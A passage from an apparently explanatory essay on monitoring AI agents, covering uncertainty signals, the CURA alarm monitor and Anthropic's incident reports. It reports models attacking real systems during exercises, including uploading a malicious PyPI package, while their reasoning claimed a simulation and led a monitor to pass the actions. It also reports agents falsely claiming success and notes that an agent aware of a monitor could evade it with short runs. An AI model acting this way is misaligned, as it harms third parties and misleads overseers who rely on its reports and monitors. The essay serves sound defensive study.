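A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard. If an agent always fails one task and always completes another, such a monitor has an AUROC of 1.0, but retrying the hard task will never help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this argument about coding agents. It makes sense to stop if the task is too hard, use a stronger model if the current one is too weak, and retry only if the failure was bad luck. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful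 and failed runs by the same model on the same task, to see how well a monitor can still tell them apart.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of uncertainty as a guide to intervention. They took 1,864 runs by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B in simulations of apps, a household and an online shop. At every step before the last, they tried each of four kinds of help and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The help was a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's feedback, a stronger model's choice of next action, or advice based on past failures.

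In the simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty signals picked out failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But all four kinds of help lowered the score of successful runs when given at a random step, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. These runs already had full marks, so their scores could only fall, and some of the loss may come from running the agent again. But an operator would face the same loss after a false alarm.

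The signals were worse at showing where to help than at detecting failed runs. Signals that detected failed runs well were no better than the others at picking out the steps in those runs where help would improve the result, and for Qwen they tended to be worse. The best signal for choosing a step was the probability the model gave to its own step being right, which was one of the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma. Even this signal's ranking of steps correlated only weakly with how much help at each step improved the result (median 0.15).

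This may be because the agent shows doubt too late. In runs that help could rescue, the best time to step in was around the middle, but the first clear mistake usually came in the last third. In the bank example, the agent may hesitate over the payment, but stepping in would have been more useful earlier, when it chose which bill to open.

Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict how much the score would change if the agent got help, instead of whether the run would fail. They set its threshold so that it would disturb only 5% to 30% of successful runs. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, by 7.8 points on average. For Gemma in the simulated apps, success rose from 69.0% to 73.4% when the monitor reviewed finished runs. When the same method was trained on failure labels, success reached only 69.3%.

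Collecting the training data is the main obstacle to using this in practice. It required restarting every run from every step, which is possible in a simulated shop but not with real payments. The signals also require token probabilities. Stated confidence was a poor substitute, because Gemma's was 100% at 86% of its steps.

### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs neither token probabilities nor restarted runs. It watches an agent that runs on qwen3.7-plus and operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, but it claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failures.

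The monitor tracks signs such as how much text the agent produces, whether it keeps announcing a new approach, and whether the screen changes in ways that are unusual for successful runs. It combines them into a score s at each step and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + s − 0.5).

The total starts at 0. If four steps score 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and −1.0, the total after each step is 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.0. A single odd step raises the total only briefly, but a long series of them pushes it past the alarm threshold.

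The researchers choose that threshold using only successful runs. They start with a very high threshold, which almost never gives a false alarm, and lower it in stages, using a statistical test each time to check that the false-alarm rate is convincingly below a limit such as 10%. They stop at the first failed test and keep the last threshold that passed. With 100 successful runs, a threshold passes only if at most four of them set off the alarm, because five or fewer alarms could too easily happen by chance if the true rate were 10%. This keeps the true rate within the limit with 95% confidence, provided that future successful runs resemble those used to choose the threshold.

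| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median steps before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. At the 10% limit, the monitor missed 58% of failures. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs, but none of the five in the word processor and media player, where agents tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. It also cannot detect an agent that carries out a mistaken plan smoothly.

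The guarantee also failed when the researchers replaced the model that wrote the agent's plans with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, and the false-alarm rate tripled. The signals still had an AUROC of 0.72, so the operator would have needed to change the threshold but not the monitor.

Token log-probabilities did worse than several of the behavioural signals, and for the desktop agent they added nothing beyond the length of the run. The researchers also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model whose token probabilities they could read in full. The best log-probability score separated its true claims of success from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.69, about the middle of the signals they tried. The number of tokens in a run predicted task failure, a slightly different target, with an AUROC of 0.82. Because this model has only 7 billion parameters, a weak log-probability signal isn't necessarily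 due to large scale.

Once a run had ended, counting tokens also predicted failure nearly as well as the full monitor. For the desktop agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.83 and the token count's was 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor did better during runs, when it caught 41% of failures on new data at the 10% limit, compared with 34% for an alarm based on tokens alone.

With the 20% limit, a stronger model stepped in after each alarm and rescued 23 failing runs. But false alarms also sent 46 successful runs back for another attempt, and eight of those then failed, so the net gain was 15 tasks. Simply stopping the agent at each alarm would have cut the success rate from 80% to 72%, even with a stricter threshold that gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

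The small model declared failure 142 times and the stronger agent never did. Their instructions differed, so this isn't good evidence that larger models hide their doubts. The stronger agent was instructed to declare failure only for errors it couldn't recover from, and to trust an earlier check that the task was possible. That check was wrong on seven tasks. On four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then carried on.

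### When reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor that reads such reasoning can catch doubts missing from the final report, but the reasoning can also obscure a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

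Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic concludes that the claims about a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor can also make it miss harm. In another incident, the same monitor caught an internal research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

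Anthropic reports no uncertainty scores for these incidents, so we can't tell whether token probabilities would have given a warning. The model's words gave none. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analysis of its internal states gave weak evidence that some of its statements expressed more confidence than those states indicated.

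### When no alarm goes off

A fading signal is hard to notice because the detector may raise almost as many alarms as before. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 calls are bad, and a detector flags 40% of the bad calls and 10% of the good ones. It raises 115 alarms, and 3.4% of the calls it lets through are bad. After the model changes, the detector flags only 10% of the bad calls, the same rate as for good ones. It still raises 100 alarms, but they are no better than flagging calls at random, and 5% of the calls it lets through are bad.

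If training makes a new model more certain about everything, an entropy threshold set for the old model may never trigger. The operator could instead flag the most uncertain 10% of calls, whatever their scores, but this helps only if bad calls still tend to be among the most uncertain.

Even before the signal faded, the lack of a flag was weak evidence that a call was safe, since it lowered the chance of a bad call only from 5% to 3.4%. To find out what a detector misses, reviewers have to check some of the calls it didn't flag. If they check 100 at random and find nothing wrong, as many as 3% of the unflagged calls could still be bad. Operators can also plant known bad calls in test runs, and should repeat this whenever they change the model.

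Providers of closed models often withhold token probabilities, so operators can't run these checks. They have to rely on stated confidence, repeated samples and the agent's willingness to ask questions, all of which training can change. An agent that asks fewer questions than its predecessor therefore isn't necessarily more certain. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one whose training had penalised unnecessary questions. That version had also missed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which Anthropic now calls a mistake. Because both changes came in the same version, their effects are hard to separate.

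### Safeguards that don't depend on doubt

Permission limits work even when the agent is certain. A company might let an agent read any bill, pay up to 50 without review, and pay more than 1,000 only with a person's approval. Between those amounts, the company could use an uncertainty score to choose which payments to review. If the score stops working, the company can lose at most 1,000 on any one unapproved payment, although it would also need a daily limit to stop the agent from making many small payments.

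Limits fail when nobody checks that they are in place. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to failures in operational security as well as the models' behaviour. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, outside testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and keep security tests offline by default.

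Independent review can catch an action that is within the agent's permissions but still wrong. Anthropic tested a classifier from its coding tool that checks each action before it runs. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. A separate reviewer can therefore still misjudge the situation in the same way as the agent.

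People outside a company can find what its own checks miss, though usually too late to stop an action. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the incidents. The arrangement helped even before the investigation was complete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, and the company found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR.

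Checks on observed behaviour fall between limits and review. They can run on every call, even with a closed model, but *CURA* shows that they miss quick, quiet failures, and an agent that knew about the monitor could avoid some of its signals by keeping its runs short. For payments, it is more dependable to have software compare the account number on the bill with the one in the company's supplier records before the money is sent. If a forged bill names a different account, this check catches it however certain the agent is.
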